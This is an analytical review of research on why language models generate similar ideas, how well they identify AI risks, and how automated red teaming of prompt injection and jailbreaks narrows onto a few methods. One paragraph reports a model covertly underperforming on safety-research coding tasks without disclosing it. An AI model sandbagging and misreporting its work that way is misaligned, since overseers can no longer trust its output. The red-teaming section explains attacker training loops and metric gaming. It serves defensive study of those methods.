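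The best-known result comes from asking people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among the ideas from ChatGPT users, 94% shared a concept with another idea in the set, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today describes the comparison group as human-only and reports that all of its ideas were unique. Axios' *Study* (2025) adds that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the largest number of unique concepts, meaning groups of one or more ideas that overlapped with no others.

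The 94% figure counts ideas that matched at least one other idea, so it doesn't mean that nearly everyone had the same one. If 50 people's ideas formed 25 matching pairs, all 50 would count as overlapping, but there would still be 25 different ideas. The figure also depends on the size of the group, because each extra person adds another chance of a match. The Mack Institute presents the toy task as a striking example, so it is probably not typical of the five experiments.

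Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the overlap was unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution", and he recommended trying five models. Using five models helps only to the extent that they produce different ideas.

### Models from different companies

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested whether different language models produce similar ideas by giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company, so that similarities between models from the same company would not inflate the result. In one test, the models and people suggested creative uses for five common objects, including a book and a fork. In Forward Flow, they started with a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent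 Association Task, they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

Wenger and Kenett turned each set of answers into one embedding, then measured the distances between models and between people. The effect size is the difference between the two average distances divided by the pooled standard deviation, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
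|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models scored about as well as the people on individual originality, so they were not simply worse at the tests. Part of the gap in the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large. Telling the models in a system prompt to give bold, original answers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The human answers were reasonably consistent with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common.

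Wenger and Kenett's results also bear on whether changing supplier would produce different ideas. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies. Wenger and Kenett thought the Llama models looked slightly more alike when they plotted the distances, but with so few models the test had almost no power to detect a difference.

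Jiang and colleagues tested more models, but their evidence is weaker because they had no human comparison. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The lower end is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, although the two studies' models and requests were not identical. Some examples are more striking than the averages. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

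In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models. They picked the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would have been one if each model's style and ideas were entirely its own and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, about 22 if answers from the same model were no more alike than answers from different models. By this measure, models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

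### Whether newer models are more alike

Most of the models in those two studies are now out of date. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) followed the trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, using 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine periods by release date and compared only models from different providers within the same period. For alternative uses of objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. For the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend did not depend on which model represented each family, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections, and the distance fell every time.

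Longer answers might explain some of the decline. Patel and colleagues did not control for length, and in Wenger and Kenett's study, a prompt that produced longer answers also made the models look more alike.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a different conclusion by using 25 measures instead of one. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. For each measure, they compared the distance between different models' answers with two others, the distance between repeated answers from one model and the distance between random answers to any request:

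*N* = (random − between models) / (random − within one model).

A score of 1 means switching to another model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. A score of 0 means the two models' answers are as different as random pairs. With embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It was about 0.80 with a measure that matches the two answers sentence by sentence, and 0.34 with one that counts shared wording. Qiu and colleagues summarise this as models saying similar things in different words.

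In the same study, eight people rated 90 pairs of answers on whether the two answers meant the same thing. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with sentence matching. So embedding similarity, the most widely used measure in this field, is a fairly rough guide to whether two answers share their content.

The trend also depends on the measure used. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 openly available models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Models may increasingly cover the same broad themes but fill in different details. If that carried over to risk work, several companies' models might suggest the same threat models but illustrate them with different risk scenarios, so the lists would look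 more varied than they were. Nobody has tested this, and the sample included only smaller models.

*IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. The prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions from every provider's models still leaned heavily towards digital technology. This is some evidence that ideas from different providers' models share themes.

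### Where the similarity comes from

Language models could come to produce similar ideas at any stage of their training or use. A model is first trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good answers (*instruction tuning*), and usually on judgements of which of several answers is best (*preference training*). When someone uses the finished model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a sampling procedure picks one.

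Language models may produce similar ideas partly because their training data overlaps. Many developers probably use the same collections of web pages, especially those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If two models learn from much the same text, the most common continuation of a phrase will tend to be the same in both. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how well chatbots match people's legal judgements, reviews this explanation along with similar model designs and training goals.

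Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide some of the best experimental evidence on this stage in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They trained a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it to write in the form "time is a ...". The metaphors included neither the five test topics nor the images the model might choose for them. The trained model still clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics, so the preference must have come from the earlier training.

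They then tried to change the model's choice of metaphor with a single extra example per topic. When the example used the metaphor the model already used most, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. The model started using an odd metaphor like this only after five to seven copies of it.

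Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models with no further training. When asked only to complete a metaphor, Llama compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added the words "Sure! Happy to help" in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. OLMo 3 and Qwen3, base models from two other developers, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common metaphor for nostalgia.

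These results suggest that much of the repetition begins in the first stage of training, at least for metaphors in small models. They do not show that shared data is the reason. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the training text in detail, and in a preliminary check, how often an image appeared in that text did not by itself predict which image a model would favour. Recent web text also contains a lot of chatbot output, so a base model may have learned from chatbots how an answer usually continues after "Happy to help".

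**Preference training.** People who compare answers may favour familiar, polished ones. If they do, preference training will make those answers more likely and equally good but unusual ones less likely. Jiang and colleagues found evidence that makes this plausible. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which stand in for human judges during training. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model wrongly scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will make that answer more likely, but this doesn't show that the higher-scored answer is the typical one.

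Studies that compare a model at successive stages of training agree that preference training adds to the similarity, but disagree on how much. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from two model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were already highly repetitive after instruction tuning, and that later stages made them only modestly more so. Qiu and colleagues studied the same families but measured the distance between models, which fell by about a third, from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Preference training may therefore increase the similarity between models more than the repetition within each one. However, both families come from the same institute, which may have trained them on more similar preferences than two competing companies would use.

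The amount of variety a model loses in training depends on the data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 models from the OLMo 3 family on 15 tasks. Models that went through the same training steps with different data lost different amounts of variety. A developer might therefore preserve more variety by changing its data, although Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment suggests that a few unusual examples would not be enough.

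**Training on other models' output.** Developers also train models on text written by other models, because it is cheaper than paying people to write it. A model trained on a competitor's answers could pick up the ideas that appear most often in them, and several models trained on the same source could become similar. In earlier experiments reviewed by Fortier and colleagues, models trained repeatedly on model-written text gradually lost the rarer parts of what they had originally learned. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is unknown how much training on other models' output contributes to the similarity between commercial models. Jiang and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why GPT and Qwen models resembled models from other families, but they could not check.

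**Sampling.** The settings that control how a model picks its words can also hide rare ideas. *Temperature* controls how strongly the model favours likely words. *Top-p*, another common setting, discards the least likely ones. At a top-p of 0.9, the model chooses only from the smallest set of words that together have at least a 90% probability. Asking many times will usually turn up an uncommon idea. But if every way of expressing an idea requires a word that top-p discards, the setting creates a blind spot, because the model will never produce that idea.

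Sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of similarity between models. Patel and colleagues turned top-p off and still found that models from different providers were growing more alike. Jiang and colleagues tried a high temperature with a sampling method called min-p, and most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. The second result is weak evidence about sampling in general, since Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

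Experiments therefore suggest that repetition begins in the first stage of training and grows in the later ones. The evidence on why different companies' models converge is weaker. A direct test would be to train several models from scratch on text with varying amounts of overlap, keep everything else the same, and compare the ideas they produce. None of these studies did that, presumably in part because of the cost.

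### What similar ideas imply for lists of risks

High similarity between two lists of risks is not necessarily bad. If two teams each find 80 of the 100 risks in the earlier invented example, their lists must share at least 60, and if both find all 100, their lists will be identical. Metaphors are different, because there is no complete list of good ones and leaving one out harms nobody. A similarity score can show that two teams had the same ideas, but the all-miss rate is needed to show whether they missed the same risks.

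The score may also barely change when two lists differ in one important item. Wenger and Kenett, like Patel and colleagues, turned each whole list of uses into a single embedding. If two companies' lists shared 19 risks and differed only in the twentieth, this method would probably rate them as nearly the same, even if one list's twentieth risk was the two agents that approve each other's invoices.

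A varied list can be just as misleading. A model could write 50 scenarios in which a bill-paying agent falls for a fraud, each with a different country, currency, industry and kind of fraudster, but none with a second agent. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they reworded their requests to encourage originality. Embedding-based measures of diversity rose substantially, but the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

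Anderson and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage by sorting ideas into categories. But they based their 181 categories on participants' ideas, so they could not include a category that no participant had thought of. The greater variety of human answers in these studies is also only weak evidence that people would find more of the risks that models miss, because nobody checked whether the additional ideas covered anything important.

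Variety also has a different value in identifying risks than in brainstorming. A company looking for one successful toy gains little from nine versions of the same toy castle. But each AI company has to test its own product for leaks of private data, even if every competitor is running the same test. It would be worrying if making a model's list more original meant omitting that risk.

How much a team should favor quality over variety depends on what it has already tested. Suppose it has time for ten tests, and that a test for a well-known risk has a 30% chance of exposing a fault, while a test for an unusual risk has a 1% chance. Ten tests for different well-known risks would expose three faults on average, and ten for unusual risks would expose 0.1. A new team should therefore start with the well-known risks, unless the unusual ones could do far more damage. Once it has tested for the well-known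 risks and fixed the faults it found, another test for the same risks may have almost no chance of finding anything, which would make a test for an unusual risk the better choice.

Variety that comes from poor answers doesn't help. The base model that compared time to a worm gave more varied answers than the model that kept comparing it to a river, but a list of AI risks with that kind of variety would take up testers' time with harms that could not happen. As Fortier and colleagues note, Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training can score higher than base models on diversity when the measure also accounts for quality. A comparable measure for risk lists would count only ideas that are new to the list and plausible for the system in question, and someone who knows the system would have to judge that.

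## What language models find and miss when asked for risks

A model's list of risks can include some that don't matter and leave out others that do. Someone who knows the system can remove an implausible risk, but nobody will notice an omission without something to compare the list with. Several studies have tested risk identification directly by asking models to name threats, hazards or harms. Most measure the quality of the risks that models list, and few measure how many real risks are missing.

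### Scenarios checked against real incidents

Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, asked 23 language models for the risks of CrossConnect, a real AI system, and checked the answers against what had gone wrong with it. CrossConnect paired 28 people for a Japanese television broadcaster to exchange ideas over five rounds of meetings. It extracted skills and interests from their profiles, calculated the pairings and used a language model to write a reason for each. A single developer ran it from home and sent the results to the broadcaster in a spreadsheet.

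Every model received the same description of CrossConnect and the same request for 25 concrete incident scenarios specific to it. The prompt listed six elements of AI safety to consider, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Each model did the task three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios across all models. One expert then compared the scenarios with the project's incident reports and emails. A scenario counted as a hit if it described something that had happened, and the *hit rate* is the share of scenarios that were hits. The expert also marked a scenario as unusable if it contradicted the description, was too abstract to act on or described a general computer problem not specific to CrossConnect.

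Hit rates ranged from 9.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 58.2% for Llama 4 Maverick Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 48.0% and GPT-4o only 16.0%. About half of o4-mini's scenarios were unusable, while all of Llama 4 Maverick Turbo's were usable. Some models also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's hit rate across its three runs was half its average, so a company that ran it once could have got a much better or worse list than usual. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the spread is still a reason not to assume that every well-known model is good enough.

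The best scenarios used details of the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a bug that left some participants with few or no partners in one of the five rounds, which was close to what had happened. Llama 4 Maverick suggested that personal information could leak into the written reasons for a match. Weaker scenarios could have applied to almost any product. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 described personal data being sent without enough encryption but did not mention that the developer worked from home. Morozumi and Hayashi found no meaningful correlation between the hit rate and varied vocabulary, complex sentences or technical terms.

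They attribute the differences mainly to how the models reason. They read the reasoning logs of eight models and identified three approaches. They then assigned each of the other 15 models to an approach by reading those models' scenarios. The averages below come from their results for individual models.

| Approach | Models | Average hit rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the system into parts, then look for risks in each | 5 | 47% | 33–58% |
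| Start from categories of risk, then fill them in | 12 | 38% | 25–48% |
| Brainstorm risks, then fit them to the system | 6 | 22% | 9–31% |

The explanation is plausible but partly circular, as Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge. For the 15 models without logs, specific scenarios were the evidence that a model had broken the system into parts, and specific scenarios were also more likely to be hits. The approach also leaves a lot unexplained, since Llama 4 Maverick and its Turbo version both fall in the top row but had hit rates of 33% and 58%. A better test, which Morozumi and Hayashi suggest as future work, would be to tell a weak model to break the system into parts before it looks for risks.

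Much also depended on one expert's view of relevance. When the expert re-rated a random tenth of the scenarios three months later, nearly all the ratings stayed the same, which shows consistency but not that another expert would agree. The rubric excludes a scenario in which an intruder steals data through the developer's home Wi-Fi as a general IT risk, but Morozumi and Hayashi praise one about malware on the developer's home computer as specific to the system. They also treat a scenario in which an ill, overworked developer makes a mistake as a sign of unfocused brainstorming, though it seems a sensible risk to list for a system that depends on one person.

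### Why a high hit rate can hide omissions

A model's hit rate can differ greatly from its coverage, the share of recorded incidents that its scenarios match. Suppose a project has ten recorded incidents. One model writes 25 scenarios, of which 14 match the same incident and 11 match none, so its hit rate is 56% and its coverage is 10%. Another model also writes 25 scenarios, and only four match, each to a different incident. Its hit rate is 16% but its coverage is 40%, so it would be more useful to a team that wanted to know what to test.

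Morozumi and Hayashi do not report how many incidents the project recorded or which ones each model found, so readers can't tell whether the models missed the same incidents. The researchers probably have the data to work this out. A table with one row for each incident and one column for each model would give both the share of incidents each model found and the share that every model missed. In the published examples, several models found the matching bug, but models that all find an obvious fault could still miss different obscure ones.

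The missing table also matters for one of their recommendations. They suggest using models from the top row for the main list, and perhaps models that brainstorm, under close human supervision, to look for "unknown unknowns". This would be good advice if the low-scoring models found incidents that the others missed, but if they found only a few of the same incidents, using them would add work without adding coverage.

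Checking predictions against real incidents is also a demanding but narrow test. CrossConnect served 28 people for one project, so a rare and serious failure was unlikely to occur while anyone was keeping records, and a model that predicted one received no credit for it. Morozumi and Hayashi also credit at least one vague prediction. They count Llama 4 Maverick Turbo's scenario, in which a bug in the algorithm produces unexpected matches, as pinpointing the real fault, although it gives a tester little idea of where to look.

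### Harms that reached the news

An earlier study, now mainly of historical interest, compared models' suggestions with a much larger set of harms. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets. They used GPT-3.5 to extract a neutral description of each technology and the harms the article mentioned. For 514 of these description-and-harm pairs, they gave the description to GPT-4 and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked each for one negative impact in one sentence. They then sorted the harms from the news and the models into ten categories, six of which appear here.

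| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% |

Both models suggested economic harms, such as job losses, far more often than the news did, and both rarely mentioned governance. Neither suggested any harms involving AI-generated content. The models come from different companies, so their similar gaps are consistent with correlated blind spots.

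The gaps may result more from the study's design than from the models. Each model gave only one harm for each description, so the results show only which harm it mentioned first. GPT-4 might have listed AI-generated content second or third every time. The categories also overlap. Deepfakes were a prominent topic under societal impacts, while the category for AI-generated content covered problems such as telling real images and voices from fake ones. A harm about deepfakes could therefore count towards societal impacts and leave the AI-generated content category empty. The governance category included calls for regulation, which are not obviously an impact of any particular product.

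Allaham and Diakopoulos also trained two models, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, on about 32,000 harms from the same news collection. As one would expect, this widened the range of harms the models named, to cover all ten categories, but it also made individual answers less reliable. About 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's were not negative impacts, compared with none from the two models without news training.

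News is an incomplete benchmark because journalists report what has happened, what people already fear and what they expect readers to care about. Only 19% of the articles mentioned any harm. All were in English, and nearly two thirds came from the United States and India. The collection ended in June 2023, when few people had used an AI agent that could pay bills, so it was unlikely to include a report of two such agents approving each other's invoices. Allaham and Diakopoulos also found no category for alienation or loss of agency, although researchers had written about both. In a shorter paper, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) add that they did not account for outlets' credibility or politics, or distinguish reporting from opinion.

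A model gains nothing in this comparison by naming a real harm that the news has ignored. The comparison also can't reveal harms that both the news and the models omit. Such omissions are quite likely because developers train language models partly on news.

### Recognising a risk and thinking of it

Models do much better when someone else names the risk. For *LITMUS* (2026), Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They used a language model to rewrite each case as a description of a planned product, with no sign of what later went wrong. They then asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether a named category of risk applied to each product. The model confirmed the risk in 199 of the 200 cases.

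A model that always answered yes would have scored 200. To check for this, Tirupathi and colleagues used 120 pairs of products and risks that ChatGPT had written to be unrelated, such as unfair discrimination by a system that decides when a car can safely change lanes. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged 32 of them. When the researchers reworded the prompt to state that the risk did not apply, it flagged 55. The model clearly did more than answer yes every time, but its near-perfect score partly reflects a tendency to flag risks that don't apply.

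The researchers chose which risk to ask about, so this is evidence about recognizing risks rather than identifying them. Still, it suggests that a company could reduce some omissions by asking the model about each risk on a long published list, instead of relying on whatever list the model produces. This would help with risks the model knows about but rarely mentions, though not with risks missing from the published list.

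Asking a model to search for evidence can make it miss real risks. Tirupathi and colleagues built a tool that looks for web sources for and against each risk. One case was based on the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. The tool found research showing that house-price models can be very accurate, and it wrongly ruled out poor performance as a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues note that the most important risk to flag may be one that has never occurred and that no literature mentions.

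A model can also omit a risk because of its dispositions rather than a gap in its knowledge. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that its work was worse. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Because the study used coding tasks, it is only indirect evidence about how a model lists risks.

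### Plausible threats and complete lists

Security teams have long drawn up threat models by hand, so researchers can compare a language model's list with theirs. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that JP Morgan Chase built for threat modeling. It converts a diagram of a computer system into a written description, identifies the components that need attention and produces a list of threats. Its prompts contain the working knowledge of the bank's security staff. The tool takes minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand.

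Eight experts each judged the tool's list for a real banking system that they had already analysed by hand. The tool used GPT-4-Turbo and produced 246 threats in total, 28 to 35 per system. The experts called 85 of them (35%) false positives, meaning threats that were not real or not possible. They agreed or strongly agreed that 142 were realistic. One system had unusually poor results, perhaps because it was a platform for other applications and not an application itself.

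These ratings measure whether the listed threats are plausible. An expert could rate 20 threats as realistic whether the system has 20 serious threats or 200. The experts' own threat models could have shown at least some of what the tool missed, but Crossman et al. decided that their colleagues' methods varied too much for those models to serve as a standard. That was reasonable for a formal score, but asking each expert to name the worst threat missing from the tool's list would still have been informative, and it would not have required a standard method.

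Researchers who use a reference list need to know where it came from. Crossman and colleagues describe ThreatModeling-LLM, a tool whose developers used Microsoft software to generate threats for 50 banking systems and had experts check them. A model can match that list perfectly and still miss whatever the Microsoft software misses.

Specialist training may not solve the problem. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked eight fairly small models to sort six known threats to 5G phone networks, based on descriptions, into standard categories such as tampering or denial of service. Models with extra training on telecoms or security texts did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Sorting known threats is easier to score than finding new ones, so this is only indirect evidence about threat modelling as a whole.

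Engineers who analyse hazards in machines such as aircraft often use a more systematic method called *systems-theoretic process analysis*. They list everything that controls the system, human or machine, and every action each controller can take. For each action they consider four types of failure, such as taking it at the wrong time or not taking it at all. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. A language model must fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a combination.

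The language model still writes the list of controllers. For the agent that pays a small firm's bills, it might list the agent, the firm's owner and the bank. The tool would then examine every action of all three. If the model left out the supplier's agent, the tool would create no slots for it, and the analysis would still look complete.

Tetteh and colleagues also measured coverage against a fixed list. They used the method to draw up safety principles for tools like their own, such as keeping a record of every call to the language model. They then had pairs of models analyse the tool's design and counted how many of 29 principles each pair's combined analyses contained. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15.

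The list is a weak stand-in for all the tool's hazards because it came largely from the same kind of analysis that the test evaluates, so a hazard that this analysis tends to miss would be absent from the list too. Tetteh and colleagues also detected each principle by searching for particular words and phrases. This search agreed only modestly with a language model's judgement of the same texts (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the figures of 26 and 15 are approximate.

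Their work also shows how easily researchers can misjudge the overlap between two lists. An early version of the tool compared two models' analyses by item labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by shared words fixed part of the problem. When Tetteh and colleagues compared meanings with embeddings instead, the share of items that matched rose by a further 43 to 61 percentage points, depending on the type of item. Two companies that compared their lists by wording could conclude that they were covering different risks when the risks were largely the same.

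### What only people or only models find

An AI company deciding how to divide risk identification between its staff and a model would want to know how many real risks the staff find that the model misses, and how many the model finds that the staff miss. Ratings of one combined or model-written list can't provide either number. Allaham and Diakopoulos offer anecdotal evidence about the second. They gave GPT-4 and their news-trained version of Mistral-7B a description of their own research and asked each model for five negative impacts. GPT-4 repeated some concerns that the paper already discussed, but each model also raised two that the researchers had not considered. One was that people might trust public decisions less if they knew that AI had influenced them.

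This shows that a model can add to experts' thinking about their own work, at least by their account, but not that it adds more than another person would. Suppose one expert finds 20 real threats to a system and a model then adds six. If a second expert would have added eight, the model's six may still be worthwhile because using the model is quick and cheap, but they aren't evidence that it can find threats people can't.

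A fair count would therefore need at least two people and two models to list risks for the same system without access to one another's lists. Someone who didn't know who wrote each item would merge duplicates and remove implausible risks. The researchers could then compare how much a second person adds to the first person's list with how much a model adds. They could also check whether the models' omissions overlapped more than the people's did. In Auspex, the bank had half of this design, with an expert's threat model and a language model's list for each of eight systems.

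### Lower estimates of the same risks

Companies usually list more risks than they have time to test, so someone has to estimate which matter most. If a model lists a risk but underestimates it, the risk may still go untested. Studies of this ranking step measure judgement about known risks, not the discovery of new ones.

The non-profit SaferAI compared a model's estimates with people's in a study of how AI could help cybercriminals. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected damage from a type of attack in a year as, roughly,

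attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Nine security experts estimated these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They also estimated how each factor would change if AI could complete increasingly difficult hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates five times, each time with a persona prompt describing a different security expert. People had already chosen the ransomware scenario and broken it into steps, so neither the experts nor the model had to think of the threat.

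The model's estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. Total risk is the product of these factors, so the differences can compound. If the model's estimates for two quantities were each 70% lower than the experts' and the rest were equal, its total would be about one eleventh of theirs. Murray and colleagues found that the model's estimates of total risk were lower and that the gap grew as the hacking tasks became harder.

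The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. One model played all five personas, so their opinions were not independent, and their closer agreement may not mean they had good reason to be more certain. The human estimates were also imperfect. One expert gave the same estimate for every hacking task regardless of difficulty, and another estimated that a factor would be lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. The study shows that the model was more conservative than these nine people, but it does not show that the model was wrong, because nobody knows the true values.

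Models from more than one company give low risk ratings. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Anthropic and Google. The models and 50 security and IT professionals read a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions about its security and rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The answers were mostly reassuring but contained some weaknesses. For example, the supplier had an inventory of only 85% of its software and updated the inventory by hand.

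The professionals' average rating was 3.60, and the models' was 1.94. Every model averaged lower than the professionals, from 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5. The professionals disagreed widely among themselves, with a standard deviation of 2.44, and there was no correct answer. But senior and specialist staff gave higher ratings than less experienced staff (3.87 against 3.12), so the models' ratings were furthest from those of the people who probably knew most. One possible reason is that experienced staff have learned to distrust how suppliers describe themselves, although Pinto and colleagues did not test this.

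The models' ratings put the answers in a similar order of concern to the professionals', with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of average ratings. A company that started with the highest-rated answers would test things in a similar order using either set. But if it investigated every answer with an average rating of at least 3, it would investigate 17 of the 18 using the professionals' ratings and only three using the models'. The number would change if it switched to another of the five suppliers, but all five models' ratings were lower than the professionals' on average.

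## How automated red teaming narrows, and how its coverage is measured

Once a company has decided which risks to test, a language model can write thousands of attacks for each one. If most of those attacks use the same few methods, the system being tested can pass a very large test and still be vulnerable to other methods. Researchers studying this problem usually give the attacker its goal in advance, so they measure how thoroughly it tests a listed risk, not how well it finds unlisted ones.

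Many recent studies cover *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Others cover *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model give help it should refuse.

### The training loop

An attacker model improves through a loop. It receives a goal, such as making a bill-paying agent send money to the wrong account, and writes an attempt. The target model responds, and a judge, either another model or an ordinary program, checks whether the attempt reached the goal. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

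One such procedure, *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of attempts at the same goal. If only success counts, a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The procedure then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same advantage whether the attacker has used the method a thousand times or is trying it for the first time.

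In an invented example, an attacker has four methods, which work 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and at first it uses them equally often. After each round, training multiplies each method's share of the attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it also shifts attempts toward the methods that work more often.

| Share of attempts | At the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
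|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (works 40% of the time) | 25% | 40% | 78.8% | 94.6% |
| Method B (30%) | 25% | 30% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| Method C (20%) | 25% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Method D (10%) | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 30% | 37.6% | 39.4% |

Training has created a blind spot in the attacker, which now uses method D about once in a million attempts even though D still works one time in ten. A team that watched only the attack success rate would think training was going well, because that rate rises in every round.

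Companies also use successful attacks to train their next model to resist them, so a narrow attacker can lead to a narrow defence. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects several examples. In an experiment by L. He and colleagues, adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of a different family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic found a related problem in early versions of Claude Opus 5.5. Training them to recognise instructions hidden in tool output made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted in.

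### Earlier ways to keep attacks varied

In 2024, OpenAI said that automated red teaming tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that did not work. The remedies developed then are now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems reuse their ideas.

One remedy is to reward novelty as well as success. In its simplest form, the reward is

*s* + *λd*,

where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *d* is the distance between the attack and the most similar earlier one, and *λ* sets how much novelty counts. Suppose *λ* is 0.5. A familiar attack that works 40% of the time, at a distance of 0.05 from an earlier one, earns 0.425 on average. A new method that works only 10% of the time, at a distance of 0.7, earns 0.45, so the attacker now has a reason to keep it. But random text at a distance of 1 earns 0.5 without ever working. Giving the bonus only to successful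 attacks removes that loophole, but the new method would then need a *λ* above 6 to beat the familiar one.

Attackers can also exploit the distance measure. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the developers of the attacker RL-Hammer found that attackers raised their diversity scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant openings.

Another remedy is an archive with one place for each kind of attack. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a grid with categories of risk along one axis and styles of attack along the other. The search takes an attack from the archive, has a language model rewrite it for another place on the grid, asks a judge to compare the result with the attack already there, and keeps the better one. Method D would stay in such an archive because it would be compared only with other versions of itself. But people choose the categories,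 so the archive has no place for a style of attack that nobody included.

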